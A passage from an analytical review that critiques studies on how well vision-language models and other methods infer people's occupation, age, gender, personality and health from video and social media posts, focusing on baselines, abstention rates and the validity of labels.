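The human judges set a low standard, so a model that beats them has not necessarily beaten someone who is good at the task. Zhang and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how far people who watched the same clip agreed with each other. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.061 for gender and about 0.001 for the other attributes. People who were picking up real clues should have tended to agree on the clips that contained them. Such low agreement suggests that much of their accuracy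 came from giving common answers whatever the clip showed, such as "single", which they chose 61.8% of the time.

People and models also did not work on the same set of clips. Sixty people judged ten clips each, and each clip received six judgements, so people saw only about 100 of the 508 clips, while the analyses of the models covered nearly all of them. The comparison sets the best model against the average person, but individual people's accuracy on occupation ranged from 6.7% to 61.1%, although some of that spread must be luck because each person saw so few clips. A fair test would give both the same clips and either make both answer every time or let people skip as many clips as the model did.

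These results suggest that an inexpensive general model could do this task about as well as a young adult with no training in it, with an advantage on gender and probably on location. They don't justify calling the models "superhuman". This level of accuracy may still be enough to matter for privacy, because a model can process thousands of clips and someone who wants to profile strangers may be content with a few high-confidence answers. For some of the models, however, high confidence was not justified.

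### The highest figures

In the text of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report higher peaks than those above: GPT-4o mini reaches 76.9% for occupation, 88.4% for age and 91.7% for gender, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B reaches 93.8% for marital status. None of these figures appears in their main results table, where the highest scores are 68.3% for occupation, 72.8% for age, and 88.3% for both gender and marital status. In that table, GPT-4o mini scores 45.0% for occupation and 48.0% for age from single frames.

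The way Zhang and colleagues chose frames may explain the gap. They attribute the gender and age figures to "a single best frame". If they chose it after seeing which frame gave the most accurate answers, the score would be higher than an average over frames, but nobody could choose a frame that way for a stranger's video without already knowing the answers.

Even if the peaks are correct, some are based on very few clips. At an abstention rate of 96.5%, the occupation figure is based on about 18 of the 508 clips. Zhang and colleagues also mention an abstention rate of 99.57% for marital status, which would leave about two.

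Some other figures look like copying errors. GPT-4o is on the list of models but has no row in the main table. Two Qwen models, one given full video and the other sampled frames, have identical abstention rates on all seven attributes, so at least one set is probably wrong. The duplication affects the correction for Qwen2.5-VL-72B but not the one for Qwen-VL-Max.

A similar doubt applies to the experiment on prompt wording. Zhang and colleagues label its results as GPT-4o's, but one row repeats Qwen-VL-Max's seven full-video scores to two decimal places, so the experiment probably describes Qwen-VL-Max. Changing the wording helped on some attributes and hurt on others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 32.5% to 42.9% on occupation and from 36.3% to 44.4% on location, but lowered it from 64.4% to 54.9% on marital status. Adding a worked example raised accuracy on education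 by about eleven points and lowered it on location by a similar amount, though the drop could have been chance. These scores also leave out "unknown" answers, so some of the changes may come from the model answering a different set of clips.

### Do the models follow behaviour over time?

Unlike a photograph, a video shows the order in which things happen. Zhang and colleagues argue that VLMs use this order, and that the risk has shifted from recognising objects to interpreting behaviour. To test this, they gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B the full video, the same video with its frames in random order, and single images. Shuffling the frames reduced accuracy on marital status from 72.0% to 61.1%, the largest drop for any attribute. They concluded that the model relied on how interactions unfolded.

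The single-image result suggests that the model didn't depend on the order of events. Given only one image, it scored 71.0% on marital status, almost the same as with the full video. If it had depended on order, cutting the video to one frame should have lowered its score at least as much as shuffling the frames did. Perhaps shuffling simply made the video harder to interpret.

The eleven-point drop for marital status may also be due to chance. This model abstained on about 90% of clips for that attribute. If the rate was similar in this experiment, it answered for around 50 clips, and the drop amounts to about six answers. Zhang and colleagues do not mark the difference as statistically significant. For other attributes, shuffling had a small or opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 42.9% to 39.1% for occupation and by one point for gender, and rose from 17.7% to 22.7% for income.

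Zhang and colleagues' broader comparison of inputs is more informative because it combines the attributes. Full video beat the average single frame by only 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of frames beat the average single frame by 4.9 points, which was statistically significant. But several frames show more of a room and the people in it than one frame does, so a model could gain from them without following any behaviour. These results do not support their conclusion that full video substantially outperforms static frames.

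They also describe two cases in detail. In one, the model inferred that a video of stone railings and reflections in water came from a female student, and its explanation cited the slow, low-angle camera work. In the other, it inferred that someone filming a shopping mall's air-conditioning systems was a male engineer. The second inference doesn't depend on changes between frames, since a single frame of ventilation equipment would suggest much the same thing. In the first case, the evidence that camera movement mattered is the model's own explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested such explanations by hiding objects that the models had cited, and found the explanations only partly reliable.

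### Footage from wearable cameras

*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, gives some independent evidence. It uses video from cameras that people wore, so the wearer's face and most of their body are out of view. It includes 5,625 clips from one existing collection and 4,000 clips of daily indoor activities from another. Each wearer also appeared in footage from a second camera, which crowdworkers used to label the wearer's gender, race and age group. The labels therefore mostly record how the wearers looked to strangers.

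The models had to answer for every clip, so these scores need no correction for abstention. On the first collection, the best results without training on labelled people were 73.2% for gender, 65.4% for race and 79.6% for age. Li and colleagues summarise this as a success rate of up to 80%. But they also report that always giving the most common answer would score 60.7% for gender, 54.2% for race and 79.5% for age. The best results beat this baseline by 12.5 points on gender and 11.2 on race, but by only 0.1 on age, even though age had the highest accuracy.

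On the second collection, filmed in people's homes, the best scores for gender and race stayed about the same, at 73.7% and 66.6%, but the best score for age fell to 57.1%. Li and colleagues point out that models with no special training held up on the new footage while models trained on the first collection got worse. That is true for gender and race, but most of the models with no special training did much worse on age in the second collection, where fewer wearers may have belonged to a single age group.

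Accuracy on the benchmark also drops when the wearer is out of view. The model with the best gender score on wearable footage from the first collection scored 73.2% from the wearer's camera and 91.0% from a camera that filmed the wearer. The 73.2% rose to 79.5% with a system that searched a pool of ordinary footage for clips of what might be the same person. Phone videos fall between these two views, since people film themselves in some clips and their surroundings in others. Zhang and colleagues found higher accuracy where people were visible for more of the clip.

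Li and colleagues also have better evidence on whether frame order matters. They trained versions of one model with the same number of adjustable parameters, but only some versions could use frame order in the last stage. Those versions did consistently better. More frames also helped, but only up to about eight or sixteen. Frame order therefore carries some information about the person behind the camera, at least for a model that has learned from labelled examples how to use it. This does not show that a general VLM uses frame order when someone simply asks it about a clip.

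### Newer models and later tests

Newer models have superseded all seven that Zhang and colleagues list, so the seven models' scores show what VLMs could do in 2025. The later benchmarks closest to theirs differ in their questions or material.

For *EgoMonth*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected about 300 hours of first-person video from 20 people, who each recorded over 20 to 120 days. The researchers wrote 1,443 multiple-choice questions about the videos, such as where the wearer last saw an object or how often something happened. The best of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 71.8% on average, compared with 94.2% for people who had watched the videos. Models did best on questions about recurring patterns such as habits, and worst on questions that required combining evidence from different moments. On questions about routes and directions, several scored close to the 25% expected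 from guessing. This suggests that following events through a long video was still hard for these models. However, Zhang and colleagues had already used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these results don't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

In *To Memories and Beyond*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They used the real archives of seven people, with 2,333 photographs and 175 videos covering more than six years. The owners explained what each item meant to them and later checked the answers to the questions about their habits and preferences, which makes those answers more trustworthy than a stranger's guesses. But the models that received a whole archive got it as written captions based partly on the owners' explanations, so the test cannot show how much a model would work out from the pictures alone.

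Other work suggests that accuracy may be better measured across a person's posts than on one clip at a time. The contributors to the 508-clip benchmark supplied about nine clips each, and someone looking at a real account could combine such clips. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, invented 50 social media users with ten posts each and planted clues to private facts in the text and images. For 63% of the facts that the posts gave away, the clues were spread over several posts. A system that formed hypotheses and checked them against further posts scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the best alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards precise answers about sensitive matters. The improvement was largest for the facts that required several posts.

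The researchers had planted those clues, and real clips may contain less helpful ones. When Li and colleagues combined a model's answers across all the clips of one wearer, gender predictions from the wearable camera improved, but predictions of race and age got worse. Combining answers helps if the errors in different clips are unrelated. If a model misjudges someone's age because of furniture that appears in every clip, it will repeat the mistake each time, and combining the answers won't correct it.

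Several recent tests separate what a model reads from what it infers. *PriMobiBench* (2026) asked models to build a profile of a user from phone screens. The models reliably recovered facts shown explicitly on the screen, but their success rate for facts they had to infer ranged from 26% to 59%, depending on the model. *MultiPriv* (2025) compared more than 50 VLMs and concluded that reasoning contributes more to the privacy risk than perception alone. If that also holds for everyday video, newer models should infer attributes better than those of 2025, because reasoning has improved a great deal since then.

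It is hard to estimate how much better a stronger model would do, because that depends on why the older models failed. Some clips contain a clue that they missed, such as a blurred sign or a uniform in the background, and a stronger model could pick it up. Other clips contain no clue, so the best any model can do is give the most common answer or say "unknown". For example, the benchmark has a right answer for income for a half-minute video of a river, but no model can infer it from the video.

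## Do the personality findings carry over to video?

Most studies of Likes and text predicted self-reported personality, whereas most video datasets contain only apparent personality, which is how strangers rated the person after watching a clip. The people in these datasets also usually talk to a camera, in a job interview or a video blog (vlog), but everyday personal video, such as a clip of somebody's kitchen, may contain no speech and no face.

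### Agreeing with strangers

Suppose five people each record a short video introducing themselves. They complete a questionnaire on extraversion, strangers rate how extraverted they seem in the videos, and a model rates them too. These are the resulting ranks, from 1 (least extraverted) to 5 (most):

| Person | Own questionnaire | Strangers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 |
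| Chloe | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Marta | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Eva | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ben is shy, but he is a teacher and used to speaking to a room, so strangers find him outgoing. Marta, the nurse with the kitchen video, is sociable, but she recorded her introduction after a night shift and seems withdrawn. The model responds to the same confident or tired voices as the strangers. Its scores correlate at 0.9 with the strangers' ratings but only 0.1 with the questionnaires.

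The strangers' ratings themselves have a correlation of 0.2 with the questionnaires. If a model does nothing but imitate strangers, its expected correlation with the questionnaires is the product of two figures:

r(model, questionnaire) = r(model, strangers) × r(strangers, questionnaire) = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

With only five people, the actual figure can easily differ from this. A real model might also use clues that strangers overlook, or be misled by clues that they ignore. If a model's ratings correlate at 0.9 with strangers' ratings, and strangers' ratings correlate at 0.2 with questionnaire scores, the correlation between the model's ratings and the questionnaire scores can be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.61. So even very close agreement with strangers cannot replace a test against questionnaires.

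Questionnaires are imperfect measures of personality too. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* that people know more than observers do about their less visible traits, such as neuroticism. Observers may be better judges of traits on which people tend to flatter themselves, such as conscientiousness. But the correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for Likes and text are with questionnaire scores, so a fair comparison with video has to use questionnaires too.

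### Fifteen-second clips and vlogs

ChaLearn First Impressions, a widely used dataset, contains about 10,000 fifteen-second YouTube clips, each showing one person speaking. Crowdworkers rated the speakers on the Big Five. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) criticises such ratings because the raters are untrained and often judge a trait by a single pair of adjectives, such as "friendly" and "reserved" for extraversion.

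Researchers often report results on these clips as "mean accuracy", which is one minus the average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that has learned nothing about individuals can still score high, because crowd ratings tend to cluster around the middle. If three speakers have ratings of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a model that always predicts 0.5 is off by 0.07 on average, so its mean accuracy is 93%. A score of about 90% therefore does not mean that a model judges nine people in ten correctly.

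R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains, is more informative, because always giving the average answer scores 0. Hickman and colleagues reviewed six earlier studies, all of which trained and tested their models on observers' ratings. Three of the studies used YouTube material and reported these values of R²:

| Trait | 408 vlogs | 939 video CVs | 10,000 fifteen-second clips |
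|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Extraversion | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Agreeableness | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Neuroticism | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

If R² is the square of the correlation, which is not true in some studies, the 0.48 for extraversion in vlogs corresponds to r = 0.69. That is far higher than is typical for Likes or text, but it measures how well a model reproduces viewers' impressions. For the video CVs, whose median length was about two minutes, the model explained almost none of the variation in viewers' impressions of conscientiousness or neuroticism.

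### Testing 27 models on strangers' impressions

All those studies trained models on rated videos. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models instead. Its benchmark, MM-OCEAN, uses 1,104 of the ChaLearn clips and converts the crowd's scores into five levels from "very low" to "very high". Each of 27 models had to rate the speaker on the five traits, explain the ratings, and answer multiple-choice questions about the behaviour in the clip.

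On average, the 27 models gave the same level as the crowd for 49.7% of the ratings, with results ranging from 36.0% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B to 64.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Random guessing among the five levels would match 20% of the ratings. Always answering "medium" would match 47.5%, and eight of the models did worse than that.

Kang and colleagues also report that about 80% of the models' errors were by one level, but always answering "medium" would be within one level of the crowd's rating 95.7% of the time. That answer would miss by 0.57 levels on average, and only nine of the models had a smaller average error. Gemini 3 Flash, at 0.42, was clearly better. Current models can therefore predict strangers' impressions to some extent without special training, although many of those tested did no better than always answering "medium".

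Average accuracy was 54.5% for extraversion, 53.8% for agreeableness, 53.3% for conscientiousness, 49.2% for openness and 37.7% for neuroticism. Kang and colleagues attribute the low figure for neuroticism to the difficulty of inferring inner emotional states from fifteen seconds of video. That is plausible, but "medium" may also have been less common for neuroticism than for the other traits, which would lower accuracy even at the same level of skill.

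Kang and colleagues counted a clip as correctly rated if the model got at least three of the five traits right. In the benchmark's best-known result, models answered fewer than half of the questions about the speaker's behaviour correctly in an average of 51% of the clips they rated correctly. Kang and colleagues call this prejudice, as opposed to perception. On average, models gave correct ratings, a good explanation and correct answers to at least half of the behaviour questions for only 10.4% of clips. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 33.5%.

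These figures do not establish that half of the correct ratings came from prejudice. To answer some of the questions, a model must identify the second at which a small facial movement occurs, or what is happening inside a box given by coordinates. A person could judge a speaker's friendliness well without being able to answer them. The models averaged 30.7% on the questions about positions in the frame, but 64.8% on questions about how one action led to another. A model that is bad at such questions will have a high prejudice rate however it arrives at its ratings. GPT-4o-mini answered 17.5% of them correctly, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing, and its prejudice rate was 87.9%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions may have raised the rates.

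The cues treated as the right evidence are also somewhat doubtful. A language model listed the behaviours in each clip, and trained annotators checked the list. Another language model, which already had the crowd's ratings, then wrote an explanation linking the behaviours to the traits. The crowdworkers who had rated the speakers played no part in this, so the "right" cues are a plausible explanation of their impressions but may not be what they noticed.

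The main limitation for the comparison with Likes, however, is that all three tasks use the crowd's ratings as the correct answers. If the crowd thought Ben was outgoing, a model that correctly recognised his shyness would lose marks. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of the 27 and may score higher, but that would only show that they agree more closely with the crowd.

### Interviews scored against questionnaires

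Hickman and colleagues trained models on both kinds of score, using many of the same people, so their study allows a direct comparison. They recruited one group of paid online workers and two groups of students, 1,073 people in all, who recorded answers to mock job interviews without a live interviewer. Three to seven psychology graduate students or research assistants, with an hour or two of training, watched each interview and rated the interviewee's personality. The researchers also had usable questionnaires from 841 interviewees.

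Software extracted the words people used, features of their voice such as pitch and loudness, and the movements of their face and head. A regression then predicted each trait from these measurements, and the researchers tested it on interviewees they had not used to fit it. The table shows the average correlations across the three groups. For comparison, the last column shows Marengo and Montag's pooled results for Facebook data.

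| Trait | Interview model and questionnaire | Interview model and observers' ratings | Observers' ratings and questionnaire | Facebook model and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Extraversion | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

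The interview models averaged about 0.41 against observers' ratings, higher than the Facebook models did against questionnaires, but only 0.10 against the interviewees' own questionnaires (0.12 in another of the paper's tables). The difference is clearest for conscientiousness, where the models could predict how conscientious a person would seem, but their predictions were almost unrelated to how conscientious that person claimed to be.

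Small samples may explain part of the poor result. Each group supplied between 170 and 382 usable questionnaires, whereas Park and colleagues trained their model of Facebook posts on 66,732 people. But the same method worked much better on observers' ratings, even though those samples were also small, at 317 to 432 interviewees per group. A more likely explanation is that the observers knew each person only from the video, so a good enough model could work out their ratings from it. People describing themselves draw on years of experience that the video does not show. Questionnaire noise was not the main problem, because correcting for it raised the individual correlations by at most 0.04.

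The results varied widely between groups. Correlations with questionnaires were 0.09, 0.30 and 0.01 for extraversion, and ranged from −0.11 to 0.25 for openness. When Hickman and colleagues applied each model to the other groups, which had answered different questions, the average correlation with questionnaires was only about 0.07, compared with 0.37 for the models trained on observers' ratings.

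The choice of ratings may change which traits are easiest to predict. When models were tested against observers' ratings, neuroticism was the hardest trait to predict, both in these interviews and in MM-OCEAN. When they were tested against questionnaires, it was on average the easiest of the five. That could be chance, given the variation between groups, but it would also make sense if people know more about their own worries than observers do. A ranking of traits from First Impressions clips therefore doesn't show which self-reported traits a model could predict from video.

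### Newer work on interviews

Language models might get more out of an interview than a regression on word counts and facial movements does. *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study, with the same first author, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did at least as well on video interviews as purpose-built models, without any special training. That result means more if the standard was observers' ratings than if it was questionnaires, because the purpose-built models in the Hickman study had average correlations of 0.41 with observers' ratings and only 0.10 with questionnaires. In the interviews with 102 people mentioned earlier, GPT-4's correlations with questionnaires were mostly around zero, which is a reason for caution.

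The same paper mentions a more favourable result from Cai and Liu, who predicted the Big Five from the movements of 70 points on people's faces in ordinary videos. Their predictions had "moderate" correlations with questionnaire scores. This is evidence that facial movements can reveal something about self-reported personality even without words. The result applies to videos that show the face clearly and to a model trained on people with known scores.

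Much of the newest work again tries to predict observers' ratings. In *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of people whom observers had rated in one set of interviews, then asked the models to rate people in another set with different questions. This reduced the average squared error by 43.8% compared with the best alternative, and by 17.0% when the two sets were swapped. The examples evidently helped the models rate people more as human observers do, but this does not mean that the models came closer to the interviewees' views of themselves.

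Squared errors are also hard to compare with correlations. *Traits Run Deep* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won the personality track of a 2025 competition on interviews with 644 people. Its average squared error was 0.123, a typical miss of about 0.35 points on the competition's scale from 1 to 5. How good that is depends on how widely people's scores differ, and it would be poor if most of them lay within half a point of each other. The system's instructions to the language model also included each person's gender, age, education and work experience, so it did not rely on video alone.

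In these studies, words mattered most for predicting personality. Li, Luo and colleagues found that features of the face or voice alone predicted personality less well than text, though adding them to text helped. For *AVI-Personality*, by Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 646 Americans applied for an invented management traineeship and answered six questions on video. Methods that combined words, voice and face did best, but only modestly better than text alone. In *A comparison of supervised machine learning models and large language models*, which also used interviews with 646 people, the language models received only the transcripts. This tests what a model can infer from what people say, and a VLM that watched the same people with the sound off might do much worse.

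Larger studies could test predictions from video against questionnaire scores. *AVI-Personality* contains a 100-item self-report as well as ratings by trained psychologists, and *Beyond traditional interviews* collected both kinds of score for 710 people.

### Is video worse than other data?

The meta-analysis *Digital data and personality*, by Hinds and Joinson, found that video, Facebook, X, the Chinese platform Sina Weibo and smartphones were all associated with weaker results than the other types of data in the analysis. This finding therefore cannot show that video is worse than Facebook data.

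The studies in a comparison of this kind also differ in more than the type of data, such as in the number of participants and the length of the questionnaire. If the video studies were small, like the interview samples above, their results could be weak for that reason alone. The result fits the low correlations that Hickman and colleagues found, but it adds little evidence about everyday footage.

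### The case for carrying the findings over

The best evidence that video contains information about self-reported personality comes from human observers. In the interview study, ratings by people who had watched only a few minutes of video correlated with the interviewees' own questionnaires at 0.33 for extraversion and 0.30 for agreeableness, close to the pooled results for Facebook data (0.39 and 0.28). The regression models reached only 0.13 and 0.11, so they did not capture most of the information about these two traits in the videos.

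A VLM might do better than those models, because it has learned how people talk and behave from a vast range of material, and GPT-4's ratings of Facebook users already resembled an onlooker's in some respects. If a VLM judged interviews as well as the trained observers did, its ratings would correlate with questionnaires at about 0.3 for extraversion and agreeableness, 0.2 for neuroticism, and 0.1 to 0.15 for openness and conscientiousness. It would then roughly match predictions from Facebook data for extraversion and agreeableness, but not for the other three traits, including openness, which Kosinski and colleagues predicted best from Likes.

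Impressions can also be informative without matching a questionnaire. Hickman and colleagues applied models trained on observers' ratings to one of the student groups, and found that predicted conscientiousness correlated with school grades at 0.11 and 0.21, as expected given that conscientious pupils tend to get better grades. But predicted extraversion correlated with the same grades at 0.22 and 0.21, while the students' own extraversion scores correlated with them at −0.05. One possible reason is that the models gave higher extraversion scores to people who said more. The models may partly have measured fluency, which could be related to grades but have little to do with sociability.

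Speech is another reason for optimism, because a transcript is text, and text does predict self-reported personality. But short clips contain few words. The students in one group spoke 951 words on average in just under seven minutes. At that rate, a person who talked throughout a 26-second clip, the median length in the benchmark of 508 clips, would say about 60 words. Peters and Matz gave GPT-4 around 3,400 words per person, so collecting as much text would take more than 50 such clips.

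Spoken and written words also differ. Hickman and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which models trained to predict personality from Twitter did not appear to work on interview transcripts. General language models may handle this change better, but they may not be as accurate on speech as they are on posts.

### From interviews to everyday footage

The interview questions in *AVI-Personality* were designed to bring out particular traits, which makes the task easier than it is with home video. One question asks people to think of times when their work or workspace was disorganised, and to say how typical that is of them. The answer is close to a spoken response to a questionnaire item on conscientiousness. Someone filming their kitchen doesn't have to answer such a question, and a messy worktop could mean that they are careless or that small children have visited.

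Shan and colleagues similarly treat assessing personality from interviews as a different task from assessing it from vlogs or daily conversation, which they describe as "first impression personality". Everyday footage is even less like an interview than a vlog is, because a vlogger faces the camera and talks about a topic they chose, while a person filming a street may be neither visible nor audible.

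Losing speech would probably affect some traits more than others. In the models that Hickman and colleagues trained on observers' ratings, words accounted for 80% to 87% of the total weight for openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and 54% for conscientiousness. For extraversion, words accounted for only 34%, the voice for 38%, and the face and head for 28%. A silent clip of a person's face could still support an impression of extraversion. These shares don't measure how much accuracy the models would lose without each source, but they suggest that results from talking-head videos are a poor guide to silent footage.

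An everyday video made for friends may show more natural behaviour than the interviews, because many of the students prepared their answers at length or recorded them several times to make a better impression. It may also show a home, a hobby or a group of friends, none of which appear in a typical interview. Interview studies cannot settle whether such clues make up for the missing speech, and the 508-clip benchmark did not test personality.

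## Do the findings on health and political leaning carry over?

People often state their health problems or politics outright, for example by posting about a diagnosis or Liking a political party, but they seldom state how conscientious they are. A model that relies on such statements may do well on Facebook but fail on a silent video of somebody's kitchen. There is also little research on health. In their review of studies up to 2018, Hinds and Joinson counted 33 that predicted political orientation from digital footprints but only nine that predicted health.

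### Facebook posts and medical records

The most trustworthy health studies compare posts with medical records. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) studied 683 patients from one emergency department, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. It compared each of the 114 with five patients who had no such diagnosis. It used only posts written before the diagnosis first appeared in the hospital's records, so the model predicting depression could not rely on people's reactions to that diagnosis.

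The model reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for demographic characteristics alone. Among the 307 patients with enough posts in every period, the AUC was 0.72 for posts from the six months before the diagnosis and 0.62 for posts from a six-month period that ended three months before the diagnosis. This pattern makes sense if the model was detecting a developing illness, and it means that a record from an earlier period would be less useful.

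Patients later diagnosed with depression wrote more about tears, pain and loneliness, and used "I", "me" and "my" more often. But the topic most strongly linked to a later diagnosis contained the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". This may be because depression often causes physical complaints. However, people who see doctors often also have more chances to be diagnosed, so the model may partly have predicted who uses hospitals.

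Eichstaedt and colleagues describe this accuracy as similar to that of depression questionnaires. They took the questionnaire results from a separate study of 1,551 elderly adults that compared questionnaires with insurance records. Questionnaires measure current symptoms, and many people with symptoms never receive a diagnosis, so a good questionnaire's results will often differ from the records. Facebook posts therefore came close to questionnaires at predicting a recorded diagnosis, which is a different task from recognising who is depressed.

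Much the same research group then looked beyond depression in *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019). They used about 20 million words from 999 patients and grouped the patients' diagnoses into 21 categories, from digestive symptoms to diabetes. For each category, they compared a model based on posts, a model based on age, sex and race, and a model that combined posts with these demographics.

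Posts predicted all 21 categories better than chance. Adding them to age, sex and race improved prediction for 18 categories, and posts alone did better than those three traits for 10. The AUC was 0.79 for pregnancy (among women only), 0.74 for diabetes, 0.66 for anxiety, 0.64 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses. Body-mass index predicted diabetes in the same patients with an AUC of 0.64.

Some of the words behind these predictions have an obvious link to the condition, such as "drink", "drunk" and "bottle" for alcohol abuse. Other links may be peculiar to the sample. The quarter of patients who most often used words such as "god", "family" and "pray" were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as the quarter who used them least, but only 49 patients had diabetes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about three to infinity. The sample was 76% female and 71% Black, and Merchant and colleagues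 acknowledge that the link with religious language may not hold in other populations. They also used posts from patients' whole timelines, so some of the accuracy may come from people writing about a condition they already knew they had.

Predictions from a person's posts can be only slightly more accurate than predictions from simple demographic facts. In *Head versus heart*, a language model's predictions from Facebook posts had a correlation of 0.31 with people's depression scores, while age and gender alone gave 0.25. Combining the posts with age and gender raised the correlation only to 0.32. A VLM that can estimate a person's age and gender from a video might therefore achieve much of this accuracy without using any information about their mood.

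### When the "patients" are people who say they are ill

Medical records are hard to obtain, so many researchers have relied on proxy diagnoses, online behaviours that they treat as evidence of illness. A typical one is a tweet that says "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia". In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested whether models trained on data from people identified this way could recognise clinical patients.

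The researchers trained three models, each on a different group of Twitter users whom earlier research would have counted as having schizophrenia. One group followed a support organisation's account, another had announced a diagnosis, and the third had made announcements that psychiatrists judged genuine after reading the surrounding tweets. The researchers trained a fourth model on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia, then tested all four on 20 other patients and nine healthy people.

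| Training group | People counted as ill | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on clinical test | Patients recognised, out of 20 | Healthy people wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support account | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Announced a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Announcement judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical patients | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

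The model with the best score on its own data did worst on the patients. Its AUC of 0.20 was worse than guessing, because in 80% of pairs of a patient and a healthy person, it gave the healthy person the higher score. The followers of a support account probably included carers, charities and mental health professionals as well as patients. The model treated "mental health", "stigma" and "help" as signs of schizophrenia and swearing as a sign of health. But some actual patients swore a lot, and one wrote mostly about travel and hobbies.

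The test was so small that a standard formula gives the AUC of 0.51 a 95% range of roughly 0.28 to 0.74. The comparison also favoured the fourth model, which was trained on data from people recruited in the same way as those in the test. The proxy models were trained on Twitter data, but 99% of the patient study's posts came from Facebook, so the change of platform may explain some of the failure. Ernala and colleagues argued that language on the two platforms was equivalent, because a similarity measure gave 0.98 out of 1 for the patients. But a similarity of 0.98 does not guarantee that a model will transfer. The same kind of measure also gave 0.98 between the patients' posts and the tweets of people who had announced a diagnosis, and the model trained on those tweets still failed.

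Even with these doubts, the drop from 0.95 to 0.20 is large enough to show that a high score on proxy diagnoses is weak evidence of performance on patients.

The datasets are another reason for caution. Farruque, Goebel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text*, checked a well-known collection of Twitter users who had written that they were diagnosed with depression, and judged only about 20% of them to be genuine cases of current depression. The comparison group consisted of users with no tweet containing the letters "depress". Because the first group's tweets included the diagnosis announcements, a program could separate the two groups almost perfectly just by searching for those letters.

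*Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) recommends comparing a proxy with clinical data for at least some participants. Such data can be collected on a useful scale. For *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (2020), Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues obtained over three million Facebook messages and 142,390 images from 223 psychiatric patients and healthy volunteers. But *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) lists reliance on proxy labels among the field's common limitations.

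Newer language models can work without training data for the task, but their predictions still need to be checked against a valid measure of health. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) asked models to identify eight emotions, such as hopelessness and loneliness, in Reddit posts. Without training for the task, the best model had an F1 score of 0.75, close to the 0.80 of the best model trained on labelled posts. The researchers then added up the emotions, giving extra weight to the most serious, and counted a total of seven or more as severe depression. About 43% of the posts in a depression forum reached that level. The test with labelled posts supports the claim that the model recognises expressed emotions, but not the inference from the emotions in one post to the writer's illness, because nobody examined the writers.

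### Depression in vlogs

Researchers have tested general models on detecting depression in video, mainly with vlogs in which people talk to the camera. *DepressionAgent* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used D-Vlog, which contains 961 English-language YouTube vlogs averaging about ten minutes, 555 of them labelled "depression". The researchers had access to 885 of the 961.

Their system needs no training on labelled vlogs. It uses a model that can process text, sound and pictures. The model first describes the transcript, the voice and 64 frames separately. It then generates arguments for and against depression, once from the transcript and once from the voice and pictures together. If the two conclusions conflict, it re-evaluates them. Whenever it classifies a person as not at risk, it checks the transcript again for anything it missed.

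| What the system received | Vlogs classified correctly (%) | F1 for "depression" |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 44.7 | 0.00 |
| Sound only | 57.1 | 0.40 |
| Sound and pictures | 63.8 | 0.55 |
| Transcript only | 89.6 | 0.90 |
| Everything | 92.4 | 0.93 |

Using pictures alone, the system identified none of the vlogs labelled "depression". Roughly 55% of the vlogs had that label, so always answering "depression" would have done better than the system did with pictures alone, and almost as well as it did with sound alone. With both sound and pictures, the system scored about nine points higher than it would have by always answering "depression". Nearly all of its accuracy came from what people said.

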